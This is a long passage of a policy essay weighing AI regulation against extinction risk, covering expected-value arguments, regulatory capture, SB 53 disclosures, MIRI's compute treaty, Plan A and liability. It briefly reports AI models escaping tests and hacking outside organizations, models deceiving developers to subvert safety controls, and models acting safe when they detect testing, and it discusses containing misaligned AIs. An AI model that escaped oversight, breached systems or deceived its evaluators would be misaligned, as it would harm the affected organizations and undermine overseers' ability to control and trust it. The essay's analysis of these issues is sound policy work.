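The $10 million figure does help with c. If the catastrophe would kill every American, Ana and Ben's cost of 0.5% is $50,000 per person, and even the 0.05% for Carla and Dan's reporting rule is $5,000 per person. A real reporting rule would cost a tiny fraction of that, so its ordinary cost hardly matters when the catastrophe is extinction. But whether the same rule is worth its cost depends on which catastrophe it is meant to prevent. For a $1 billion accident, the kind of disaster that state bills mention, 0.05% is only $500,000, and a rule could easily cost more.

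### What delay costs the living

A regime that delays superintelligence could have a much larger cost than paperwork, if superintelligence would cure aging. This is the cost that Bostrom counts. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

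(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If the technology added only 20 years, the threshold would be one third.

The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching, but hardly anyone in the debate faces only those two options. Bostrom's more useful models allow waiting while safety research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% of its current level each year, his formula implies waiting until it reaches about 19%. At that level, another year of research removes about two percentage points of risk, while about 2% of the people who would have survived a launch die of something else in the meantime. The wait is a little over nine years if the risk starts at 50% and eight months if it starts at 20%. If it starts at 5%, the formula implies launching immediately.

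Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In many of his models, the best course is therefore to hurry to that point and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. He adds that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, because a pause might be badly timed or badly run.

Haggstrom is unimpressed by this caveat and thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for what he chooses to publish first. He also doubts that the calculation reflects what people want. He expects that if you asked an average person what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, they would think you were on drugs. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence, and he notes that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.

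In the online discussion, the researcher Jan Kulveit objected that a count of healthy years leaves out things people want, such as for the world not to end. Another commenter complained that the moral assumptions determine the answer in advance. Bostrom replied that he had done the same kind of exercise in earlier papers for the view that counts all future people. He also thought governments behave more as if they cared about current citizens than about everyone who might ever live.

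The commenter is right that the conclusion depends mostly on the assumptions, but that is a reason to find out which ones a person holds. Some are also empirical. One reader asked why Bostrom hadn't given more attention to curing aging without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, so people who care only about those now alive could support both a pause and a large medical research budget.

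### When a high risk makes prevention less valuable

Bostrom's calculations exclude future generations. How much they would add to the case for caution depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad shows that people who think extinction is very likely may have less reason to expect humanity to have a long future.

Suppose that each century of human existence has value v and that every century carries the same extinction risk, r. Humanity gets through the first century with probability 1 − r, through the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of all the centuries adds up to v(1 − r)/r, so the whole future is worth only four centuries if r is 20%, but 999 centuries if r is 0.1%.

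Now suppose that some action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and doesn't affect later centuries.

1. The chance of surviving this century rises by f·r.
2. Surviving is worth this century plus everything after it, which is v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r.
3. The action is therefore worth f·r × v/r = f·v.

The risk r cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk was 20% or 2%. A higher risk means there is more danger to remove, but also that humanity, if saved, will probably die out sooner. A cut of one percentage point is worth less to a pessimist. Going from 20% to 19% is worth a twentieth of a century, while going from 2% to 1% is worth half a century.

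In the inequality, L now shrinks as p rises, and the benefit p·e·L equals e·v, which does not depend on p. So if Ana tripled her estimate of the danger and thought it would stay that high in every later century, licensing would prevent no more expected loss than before.

Thorstad's opponents usually reply that humanity is in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils" and will be fairly safe if it gets through. Thorstad agrees that this would change the result. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% after that, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century, because humanity probably won't reach safety whatever we do now.

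Thorstad doubts that the dangerous period will be short. Growing wiser or settling other planets seems unlikely to reduce the risk quickly enough, and a colony on Mars would offer little protection from a superintelligence that had taken over Earth. But he sets aside the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period, for example by putting the world under a single body able to manage every other risk. This is a large omission here, because many people who fear superintelligence expect it to bring either extinction or lasting safety, and his result has much less force against their view.

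*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that near-certainty either way about humanity's long-term survival would be overconfident. This uncertainty favors prevention. If the yearly extinction risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.01%, humanity's expected future is 5,500 years, the average of 1,000 and 10,000. Similarly, someone who gives the short time of perils only a 10% chance should still value that cut in this century's risk at more than one and a half centuries.

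Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, find a related effect in ordinary economic behavior. When people care about their descendants, the risk of their own death need not make them impatient, because their children will outlive them, but extinction leaves no descendants. For a family line of constant size, consumption t years from now gets a weight of (1 − M)^t, where M is the yearly extinction risk. A higher M therefore makes people care less about later years and less willing to invest in preventing extinction. However, the derivation holds M constant. An investment that permanently lowered M would make later years count for more, which would strengthen the reason to invest.

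Prevention can still be worth its cost. A tenth of a century of human life is worth much more than most regulations cost, and Jones's spending results leave out future people entirely. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that governments should use ordinary cost-benefit analysis of this kind, which already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They think the argument from future generations goes too far, because it would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which a democratic government can't impose.

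### Precaution

Some people think expected value is the wrong rule when everyone might die. Stronger forms of the precautionary principle require regulators to act against a serious threat before anyone has proved it is real. Maximin, a related rule, requires them to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has criticized both. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he argued that a strong precautionary principle forbids everything, because regulating and not regulating both carry risks. *Maximin* (2020) calls the maximin rule a terrible idea for most regulation. He allows that it can make sense when nobody can assign probabilities and the worst case is dreadful, but the choice becomes hard again if avoiding the worst case means giving up enormous gains. Avoiding the worst case with AI might well mean giving up gains of that size.

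Bostrom lists many ways a pause could itself be dangerous. An exemption for national security could push AI work into the military. Countries that signed a treaty could accuse each other of cheating and end up in conflict. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people unwilling to pause later, when it would help more. If any of these could end in catastrophe, someone who applies the precautionary principle to AI should apply it to the pause too.

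Maximin also can't tell us whether to support Ana's licensing law. The law would leave most of the risk in place, so the worst outcome is extinction with or without it. The same goes for any regime that leaves even a small chance of extinction. A more workable rule is to choose whatever makes catastrophe least likely, regardless of the ordinary cost. This means dropping c from the inequality and supporting a regime whenever p·e is greater than q.

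Ana and Ben would reach the same verdicts under this rule as before. It changes the verdict only for regimes with a small net benefit. For example, a law that removed one percentage point of risk and added 0.8 would pass the precautionary test, but it would fail the original one if c were 0.5%. The precautionary rule therefore settles arguments about cost, but not Ana and Ben's argument about whether licensing makes the world safer.

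### Whether the probabilities mean anything

All these calculations require a value for p, and there is a good case that nobody has one. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who developed the "normal technology" view, argued in 2024 that governments should not base policy on forecasts of AI extinction. Humanity has never gone extinct, so there are no past cases to count and no established theory for calculating the chance. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgment, and nobody can check their record on events of this kind.

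The available numbers give some support to this. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Ana's break-even point is 5%, so if she took her estimate from the survey, her support for licensing could depend on that wording.

But a lack of precedents is not evidence of safety. Growiec and Prettner point out that people can dismiss a risk for lacking precedents no matter how large it is, and that if it happens, nobody will be left to notice the mistake. A legislature that does nothing because the numbers are unreliable is acting as though p·e − q were less than c, and it has no better evidence for that.

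A rough estimate of p is often enough, because one only has to know whether p is above or below the break-even point. Carla's break-even point is 0.1%, so she can support the reporting rule whether p is 1% or 20%. Ben can oppose licensing at any p up to 30%. When the plausible range includes the break-even point, as it does for Ana, the objection succeeds, and she should be much less confident than her arithmetic suggests. The estimates of e and q deserve at least as much suspicion as those of p, since people have argued about them less and hardly any surveys cover them.

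Narayanan and Kapoor favor policies that would help across a wide range of risk estimates, including when the risk is negligible. The ordinary benefits of such policies make c negative, so they satisfy the inequality even when p is zero, provided q is small.

Unreliable estimates are also a reason to collect better ones. In one of Bostrom's models, nobody knows at first how dangerous a new system is, but safety tests give imperfect information about it. The best plan in that model is for developers to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. This does better than any fixed delay, but only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failed test.

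## Whether government rules would reduce the danger

Tabarrok opens his essay by observing that concern about AI safety and calls for government control of AI are highly correlated, and he thinks they shouldn't be. In terms of the inequality, he grants that p is worrying, but he expects e to be close to zero for the rules governments would actually pass and q to be substantial. If he is right, a higher p does not strengthen the case for regulation. It could even weaken the case, since bad rules might make an existing danger worse in proportion to its size.

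### Tabarrok's mechanism and the replies

Tabarrok argues that governments neglect harms that fall abroad or after the next election. He points to public debt and climate change, where they have passed trillions of dollars in costs to future generations and still subsidize fossil fuels. The comparison is strongest if the catastrophe is far off. If superintelligence could kill everyone by the end of the decade, as the engineer whom Miotti quotes believes, the victims would include many current voters and the officials themselves. Seth Herd made a similar point in the comments, writing that politicians care about their children too and that very few of them had even understood the argument yet.

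Organized interests are another problem, because a small group that stands to gain a lot from a rule will lobby for it, while the people it burdens hardly notice. Tabarrok's evidence is the May 2023 Senate hearing where Sam Altman testified. Amy Klobuchar asked about royalties for local news, and Marsha Blackburn asked about royalties for the country singer Garth Brooks. Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's warning that superhuman machine intelligence may be the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Tabarrok concludes that fear of AI mostly gave the senators support for their pet projects.

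One early hearing is weak evidence, and some of what he inferred from it was wrong. He wrote that no government would seriously consider regulating misaligned AI, but California's SB 53, a disclosure law for frontier developers, took effect in January 2026. The incidents that developers must report include a model deceiving its developer to subvert safety controls, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

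The third part of the mechanism is military competition. Tabarrok writes that governments regulated nuclear technology strictly, yet they raced each other to build the weapons and held back civilian power. He expects the same with AI, so that overall progress slows while the most dystopian uses speed up relative to the rest.

David Mathers replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that regulating companies and funding military AI are separate decisions, so a state can spend heavily on military AI whether it regulates OpenAI heavily or lightly. He added that the armed forces draw on commercial research, so slowing the companies would slow the military as well. Tabarrok's argument also depends heavily on the word "relative", but the military's relative share of the risk can rise while total risk falls. If private AI accounts for eight percentage points of risk and military AI for two, a rule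 that halves the private risk and leaves the military risk unchanged raises the military share from a fifth to a third but cuts total risk from 10% to 6%.

Tabarrok's best example of a rule that backfired is the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes US agencies study the environmental effects of projects before approving them. Environmentalists in the 1970s got more or less what they asked for. Tabarrok says the law now exempts some oil and gas projects but not solar or wind farms, and so obstructs the move away from fossil fuels. A commenter called tlevin answered that this supports only the claim that governments will regulate AI badly by default. To show that campaigning for particular rules does net harm, Tabarrok would need to show that such failures are more common than successes like the Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded gasoline and CFCs, or more relevant to AI. CFCs are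 an awkward case for him, because they damaged the ozone layer worldwide and over decades, which is the sort of harm he expects governments to ignore. (Industry did have substitutes for CFCs. Nobody has a substitute for superintelligence.)

Another commenter, Mjreard, thought Tabarrok was comparing the wrong options. Mjreard argued that the people who persuaded Germany to invest in solar research in the early 2000s could not have gotten a libertarian energy policy instead. Germany's other energy policy would have been just as bad without the research, which in Mjreard's view did enormous good. Tabarrok called this fair, but he still thought that campaigns built on fear would increase support for bad rules as well as good ones.

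Mathers and Oliver Sourbut, who worked at the UK's AI Safety Institute, also pointed to the people governments were hiring. The US commerce secretary had just appointed the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to a senior post at the American institute. Sourbut said his own colleagues took misalignment seriously, but called the situation "contingent and precious". He was right to be cautious, because nine months later a new US president was describing AI safeguards as a threat to American technological leadership.

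### Rules that aim at the wrong thing

A badly aimed rule can take up safety workers' time. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* argues this with a short story about Alice, who works on an AI company's safety team. She suspects that a new model has unexplored dangerous abilities, but the federal regulator won't approve the model until it gets better at recognizing people with facial tattoos and piercings, so her manager orders her to work only on that. Congress wrote the rules before anyone had invented the technique that worries her. The author compares the rules to the review boards that approve research on human subjects, and adds that there are nearly as many theories of AI safety as there are theorists.

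Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, call this regulatory mismatch. Their main example is a 2023 exercise at MIT in which students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how to cause a pandemic. The results led to proposals to restrict or license language models. Guha and colleagues found that browsing Wikipedia gave much the same pointers, and suggest that controls on laboratories and suppliers of raw materials might do more good. A test of an early ChatGPT is weak evidence about the models of 2026. Still, anyone proposing to regulate AI because of bioweapons should explain why the model is the best place to intervene.

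They also describe value conflict, which occurs when a law has conflicting goals. For instance, checking an AI system for racial bias may require personal data that a privacy rule prohibits companies from collecting. Alice's regulator has the same problem, since work on its fairness clause leaves less time for catastrophic risk.

The natural reply is to write narrow rules. Mjreard said most people he knew of in AI policy already promoted measures aimed only at catastrophic risk. A legislature can also avoid fixing one year's theory of safety in law. Bengio recommends laws that set out principles and leave the regulator to adapt them, as in American aviation. Either approach would probably have spared Alice the tattoos. But a flexible law depends more on whoever interprets it, so it is a weaker answer to people who distrust the regulator.

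### Slowing the careful developers

Rules don't bind developers outside a government's reach. In another of the stories, a hit film about AI killing everyone leads the United States to shut down its AI companies. Researchers leave for India and Australia, China keeps developing AI, and within one to four years the technology returns to its earlier level, but the leading countries now care less about safety. The author doesn't think this exact sequence is likely but expects something like it if the most worried people get their way. Herd, who is much less hostile to regulation, also thought its biggest risk was a change in who leads, because the current leaders seemed relatively well-intentioned to him.

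Politicians use the same reasoning against far lighter rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the idea that a country should drop safety rules, win the AI race, and deal with the harms afterward. He argues that this makes sense only if a lead would last, safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and winning makes a country safer on balance, and he rejects all three assumptions.

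His evidence against a lasting lead is fairly strong. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9.26% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity and drew $109 billion in private investment, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Computing costs fall quickly, developers release many models openly, and researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs.

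The evidence that rules cause little delay is weaker. In a pilot of the AI risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency, 67% of participating companies said the framework had streamlined their internal reviews. The framework is voluntary, so this is weak evidence about licensing. Abiri also notes that the US drug regulator cut its median approval time from 26.6 months to 9.9, which shows that a regulator can speed up, but not that companies would be slower without one. But he also reports that a Chinese security assessment held back a Baidu chatbot for about six months, and he accepts that badly designed rules cause delay.

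These two parts of his argument don't fit together very well. If the gap is under 2%, a delay like Baidu's could put another country ahead. If everyone catches up within months, winning the race is less valuable, but one country's safety rules will also protect the world only briefly unless other countries adopt them too.

His last point matters more to people who accept the risk premise. Finishing the race first gains a country nothing if nobody can control the resulting system. Bengio, who prefers democracies to autocracies and worries about Chinese dominance, says that a rogue superintelligence would not stop at borders and everyone would lose. A careful country in the lead may be more likely to keep control, but only if it uses its lead to slow down and work on safety. A country that has dropped its rules to get ahead would need a reason other than those rules to slow down.

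Bengio therefore wants the rivals to coordinate. He thinks a treaty needs a shared interest, which avoiding extinction provides, and a way to verify compliance, which is harder to get because software is easy to hide. He fears that governments will keep racing because they see a rival's supremacy as a concrete threat and loss of control over AI as speculation.

The history Abiri recounts suggests that this fear is reasonable. China dropped blanket licensing from its 2023 rules for generative AI, apparently to help its companies. At that year's summit in Britain, governments' only binding commitment was to meet again. Abiri may well be right that racing is foolish, but Tabarrok predicted that governments would race anyway.

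### Concentrated power and capture

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2023) argues that strict rules on developing models become more dangerous as AI becomes more powerful. A general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, can always be used for harm, so the only way to guarantee safe use is to keep the full model inside a few companies and give everyone else a restricted service. If AI is extremely powerful, the people with the full model then have an enormous advantage over everyone else, including governments. Ambitious people will try to get jobs where they can use it, and criminals will try to steal it, which is feasible because a model is a file of numbers. A board that decided who could build such models might be the most powerful group in the world.

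Howard would regulate what people do with AI. Those who use it to cause harm would be liable, and anyone connecting it to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose this and in some cases pass a safety check first. His case for leaving development unregulated depends on the claim that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. Events in 2026 have weakened that claim. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, an OpenAI model escaped a controlled test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models broke into three outside organizations during testing. A rule that covered only finished applications would not have applied to these incidents.

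Howard also wants powerful models to be open to all, so that defenders outnumber attackers. Bengio doubts that numbers would be enough, because someone could develop a bioweapon in secret and release it before any defense existed. He adds that training costs will leave only a few organizations at the frontier. If so, power would be concentrated even without licensing, though licensing could make it worse. He would require those organizations to put independent scientists and members of civil society on their boards, and to give trusted researchers controlled access to their systems.

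Large companies might also gain control of the rules. In another story from *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a small group asks for computing power to run a harmless experiment on how models work internally. The regulator refuses, while defense contractors and big AI companies get approval by filling in a web form designed for requests like theirs. Kokotajlo similarly worried that the rules under discussion in 2024, which centered on testing models and fixing the problems found, could end up restricting everyone except the biggest labs. He said his disillusionment about this was part of why he left OpenAI.

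California's case looks different. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after the tech industry lobbied against them. That is a kind of capture, but it mainly lowers e, because the weakened disclosure law does less good but doesn't give any company a monopoly. The law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it burdens large developers more than their small competitors.

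OpenAI has since asked California to make SB 53 stricter. Engadget reported that the company wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for behavior that could breach another organization's security. OpenAI's own model had just breached Hugging Face's security, and the company would have to follow the rule too, so the proposal looks less like an attempt to raise rivals' costs. A good way to detect regulatory capture is to ask who would find a rule hardest to obey. By that test, a licensing scheme with expensive paperwork is much more suspicious than this proposal.

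### What regulators would need to know

In *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance*, the International Center for Law & Economics argues that neither the federal government nor the states have the knowledge, incentives or capacity to regulate AI effectively. Guha and colleagues raise the same worry in more detail. They argue that some proposals require technology or institutions that don't exist, such as a reliable way to watermark AI-written text. When they wrote in 2024, no US agency had the staff or money to audit AI systems, and private auditors might not be independent or accurate. Licensing is especially demanding because someone has to decide in advance what counts as safe enough.

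They still see a role for government. They recommend that developers report harmful incidents, as drug companies do, and that government find ways to supervise outside auditors, but they advise against a new AI super-agency. Bengio suggests that competing nonprofits could design the safety tests, so the state would need to know less.

SB 53 takes a similar approach. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. California responds by letting the companies, which have most of the expertise, choose their own safety practices and publish the evidence, while the state checks their claims. This is a sensible way to deal with ignorance if the state can check those claims. Ziosi and colleagues say California still needs to be better able to evaluate models and to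 get more complete information about serious incidents.

### What the first laws have changed

The evidence on how existing rules affect developers is recent and mostly about documents. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it was too early in February 2026 to assess in detail how the new transparency laws would affect companies' practices or the risks.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. In the framework it published in May 2026, OpenAI promised to rate each new model's risk from one to three in four categories, including loss of control.

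Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused the company of breaking the law at least three times. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full version, and then GPT-6 Astra without publishing any of these ratings. It had assessed the models under an older internal framework, which doesn't cover loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Whoever is right, the law gave outsiders a promise to hold the company to. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to have these duties.

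A law that makes companies keep their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of the safety frameworks of seven developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Where the company had published an explanation of its revisions, a reader relying on it could not have told what had changed, and in which direction, for 64% of the significant changes. For instance, one of DeepMind's warning thresholds was AI that substantially accelerates research, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 rate. DeepMind later removed the doubling figure while announcing that it had "sharpened" its thresholds.

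SB 53 requires a company that changes its framework to publish a justification within 30 days. This doesn't seem to have made revisions easier to follow. The share of hard-to-identify changes rose from 60% in revisions completed before the law took effect to 67% afterward, while the share of weakenings fell slightly, from 78% to 72%. Zhu draws no causal conclusion, because the comparison rests on three revisions before the law and five after. AI models also did much of the coding, and no second person checked it independently. The law's effect is clearer in Anthropic's compliance document, which repeats the statute's language on revisions almost word for word. The document also includes a list of changes, which the statute doesn't require, but Anthropic has withdrawn the earlier versions, so nobody can check the list against them.

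The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that this duty depends on an uncertain definition of "serious incident".

So far, these laws have changed what companies write down, but it isn't clear that they have made any model safer. This somewhat supports the view that regulation does little. It supports the view that regulation makes things worse much more weakly, because these laws are light disclosure rules, while the stories about Alice and the emigrating researchers concern approval regimes and bans.

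### Distrust as a reason for a stricter rule

People who doubt that governments can regulate AI well don't always favor less regulation. The economist John Cochrane has argued that regulators failed to foresee the effects of technologies from the printing press to the internet, that they lack the knowledge to do better with AI, and that industry tends to capture them. He would rely on competition and the rule of law. One reader of his essay, generally a fan, agreed that governments would probably regulate AI badly, but favored an international pause on AI development because it would require less government competence on technical details.

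Under a pause, an official has to find out whether someone is training a large model, which is easier than deciding whether the finished model is safe.

But a pause would require governments to detect hidden projects in foreign countries. Howard argues that effective limits on computing power would lead to surveillance of personal computers, since people can link their machines over the internet to train a model together. Someone would also have to decide when AI was safe enough for development to resume, which requires the technical judgment that the pause was supposed to make unnecessary.

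Why a person distrusts government also matters. Someone who thinks officials mean well but don't understand AI has a reason to prefer simple rules, and a pause is among the simplest. But Tabarrok mainly distrusts governments' motives. A government determined to win a military race would want the national-security exemption Bostrom warns about, however simple the rule.

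## How people who agree on the danger reach different regimes

Doubts about government explain only part of the disagreement. Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety published the 2023 statement on extinction, thinks great powers should threaten sabotage to deter one another from building superintelligence. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, want the same powers to sign a treaty that halts frontier AI. Kokotajlo wants a treaty that slows AI's progress without stopping it. They all accept the danger, so their differences must come from their other beliefs, mostly about which regimes would work.

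### Halting frontier AI

MIRI's proposed treaty is one of the strictest proposals worked out in detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the computation anyone may use to train a model. Training with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations would be illegal. Developers would need approval and monitoring to use between 10^22 and 10^24, and would face no restrictions below that. The ceiling is low enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. People could keep using existing models.

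Governments would enforce the limits by controlling AI chips, which are expensive and come from only a few factories. Police and intelligence agencies would find existing chips, and nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. An H100 performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second in training, so a hidden cluster of 16 would need about two years to reach the ceiling.

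Better algorithms would gradually make these limits ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10^22 operations would produce a model that takes 10^24 today, and home computers would eventually become dangerous. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable. Some research, such as work on training a model across scattered machines, could also make the monitoring ineffective, which *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives as another reason for such a ban. According to Scher and colleagues, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted research, so inspectors could interview the researchers and rely on whistleblowers.

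The case for a halt depends on the belief that nobody will learn to align a superintelligence in time unless everybody stops. On this view, a license wouldn't help because the regulator doesn't know how to make a superintelligence safe either. Scher and colleagues also doubt that anyone can predict when models will become dangerous, so they would rather stop too early. They want everyone to stop, for decades if necessary, because a Chinese company might catch up in about six months if only the United States paused.

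They concede that keeping track of chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government. But they think the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence.

### Slowing down together

Some people agree with nearly all of this but object that the treaty wouldn't last. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models one reason. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that cheats needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier, and its rival has less time to respond. In Gan's numerical example, cooperation holds for 18.9 months. If the two countries also do matched safety research that each can verify, it holds for 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8. The numbers are only illustrative, but even the longest is far short of decades. MIRI's ban on algorithmic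 research would make the time a cheater needs shrink more slowly, though the treaty lets factories keep making chips.

In July 2026 Kokotajlo and five co-authors published a plan that starts from this problem. *AI 2040*, from his nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, describes a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of it, explains the reasoning in *Introducing Plan A*. Under the plan, the United States and China would take joint control of new chips, locate about 98.5% of the existing ones and put them in data centers that each side can inspect. They would then raise the permitted level of AI ability together. In the mid-2030s, when AIs had reached roughly the level of the best human minds, both countries would stop there and set huge numbers of these AIs to work on alignment, inside data centers the AIs couldn't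 escape.

The plan moves fairly fast because its authors expect the deal to break down eventually. Alexander points out that the nuclear treaties START and New START lasted a few decades before collapsing, while the Iran deal barely lasted two years. The authors also calculate that a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips could succeed in somewhat more than a decade.

The choice of regime then depends on what the genius-level AIs can do. Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable with enough time, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, and Plan A assumes that guards and monitoring can get useful work out of even somewhat misaligned AIs. Scher and colleagues call relying on automated alignment research "an irresponsible gamble with immense stakes". They think early AIs may be too weak to solve the problem, and that AIs strong enough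 to solve it would be much more dangerous to build. The disagreement remains even though Kokotajlo and his Plan A co-author Thomas Larsen gave feedback on drafts of MIRI's paper.

They also disagree about research that improves algorithms, which MIRI would ban and Plan A would make public. The subtitle of *Total research transparency would be nice* gives the reason for publishing: "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". Publication would also give each discovery to anyone running a secret project, so it makes much more sense if governments are already watching nearly all the chips. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a simpler approach, in which an international agency lowers the computation limit as algorithms improve, though this would stop working once the limit reached ordinary computers.

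### Licensing the developers

Miotti's organization, ControlAI, wants countries to turn their AI safety institutes into independent regulators that license frontier developers and check models before, during and after development. It would also ban some abilities, such as a model copying itself without permission. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* proposes outside audits and a license for every frontier model. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require federal testing before release, with daily fines for developers who refuse, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

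Anyone who prefers a license to a ban assumes that an official can tell a safe model from an unsafe one. This is plausible for a model that might help someone make a virus, since experts can test whether it can give that help, but much less plausible for a model that behaves well because it detects that it is being tested. Licensing also requires trust in whoever grants the license, and in 2026 the United States had licensing without rules.

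On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order stating that nothing in its section on frontier models authorized mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which removed them from public access. OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request until officials approved a wider launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts these events and argues that a president with this power could secretly give one party early access to a model before an election, or hold back a company he disliked.

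The Center for American Progress accepts that frontier models are dangerous and that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate. It would let a president restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress. So its objection concerns the authority premise more than the danger, and a licensing statute could address most of it. A statute couldn't address MIRI's objection, because even an honest and careful agency wouldn't know how to align a superintelligence.

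### Finding out first

Other people respond to uncertainty by trying to reduce it before deciding on anything stricter. *The FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill from July 2026, would require transparency reports, independent audits and incident reports, and would create an emergency power to act on what they reveal. One commentary, *Congress moves at tech pace*, calls it "a visibility bill at heart". The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, a hundred times the level at which MIRI would make training illegal.

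Information might be worth waiting for. Suppose Ana, the imaginary supporter of licensing, thinks the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 2% or 18%, which averages to her estimate of 10%.

- If she supports licensing now, its expected net benefit is 1% of the loss.
- If she finds out the true figure first, she will support licensing only when the danger is 18%. Licensing is then worth 2.6%, so her expected benefit is half of that, or 1.3%.

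Waiting is therefore better for her unless the delay would lose her more than about 23% of licensing's benefit, in which case she should support the license now. The investigation doesn't help Ben decide about licensing, because he would oppose a license at both 2% and 18%.

The case for disclosure first depends on warning signs arriving early, people recognizing them, and the signs being able to change what somebody does. The record so far is mixed. In 2026 models broke out of tests and hacked outside organizations, which was a fairly clear warning, but frontier development continued. Reports are more useful if a legislature decides beforehand which findings would trigger which restrictions.

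Scher and colleagues start from the same uncertainty and conclude that limits should come first, because a test can only find a dangerous model after it has been built. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, has a less drastic complaint. In *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, it objects that neither existing laws nor the current proposals require a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk, so a company could comply by publishing an honest account of a terrible plan.

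Supporters can reply that disclosure commits them to very little. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends transparency along with faster work on verification technology, so that countries could trust a deal if they later wanted one. It also recommends extending the American lead over China, which advocates of a halt would like much less.

### Making developers pay

Liability appeals to people who accept the danger but distrust detailed rules. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, discusses it in *d/acc* (2025). He thinks SB 1047's main weakness was that it was tailored to the technology of its day. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and soon afterward DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million. Under liability, people pay for the damage they cause, so lawmakers don't need to predict what AI will cost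 or how it will work.

Buterin would put much of the liability on users, since they decide what a model does. He expects this to push companies toward AI that follows its user closely and away from independent agents. But a user may be too poor to pay for a catastrophe, so he would also hold developers liable, along with the companies that offer their models as a service. He also suggests making the owners of computers and other equipment liable if an AI hijacks it to do catastrophic harm, which would give many people a reason to improve their security.

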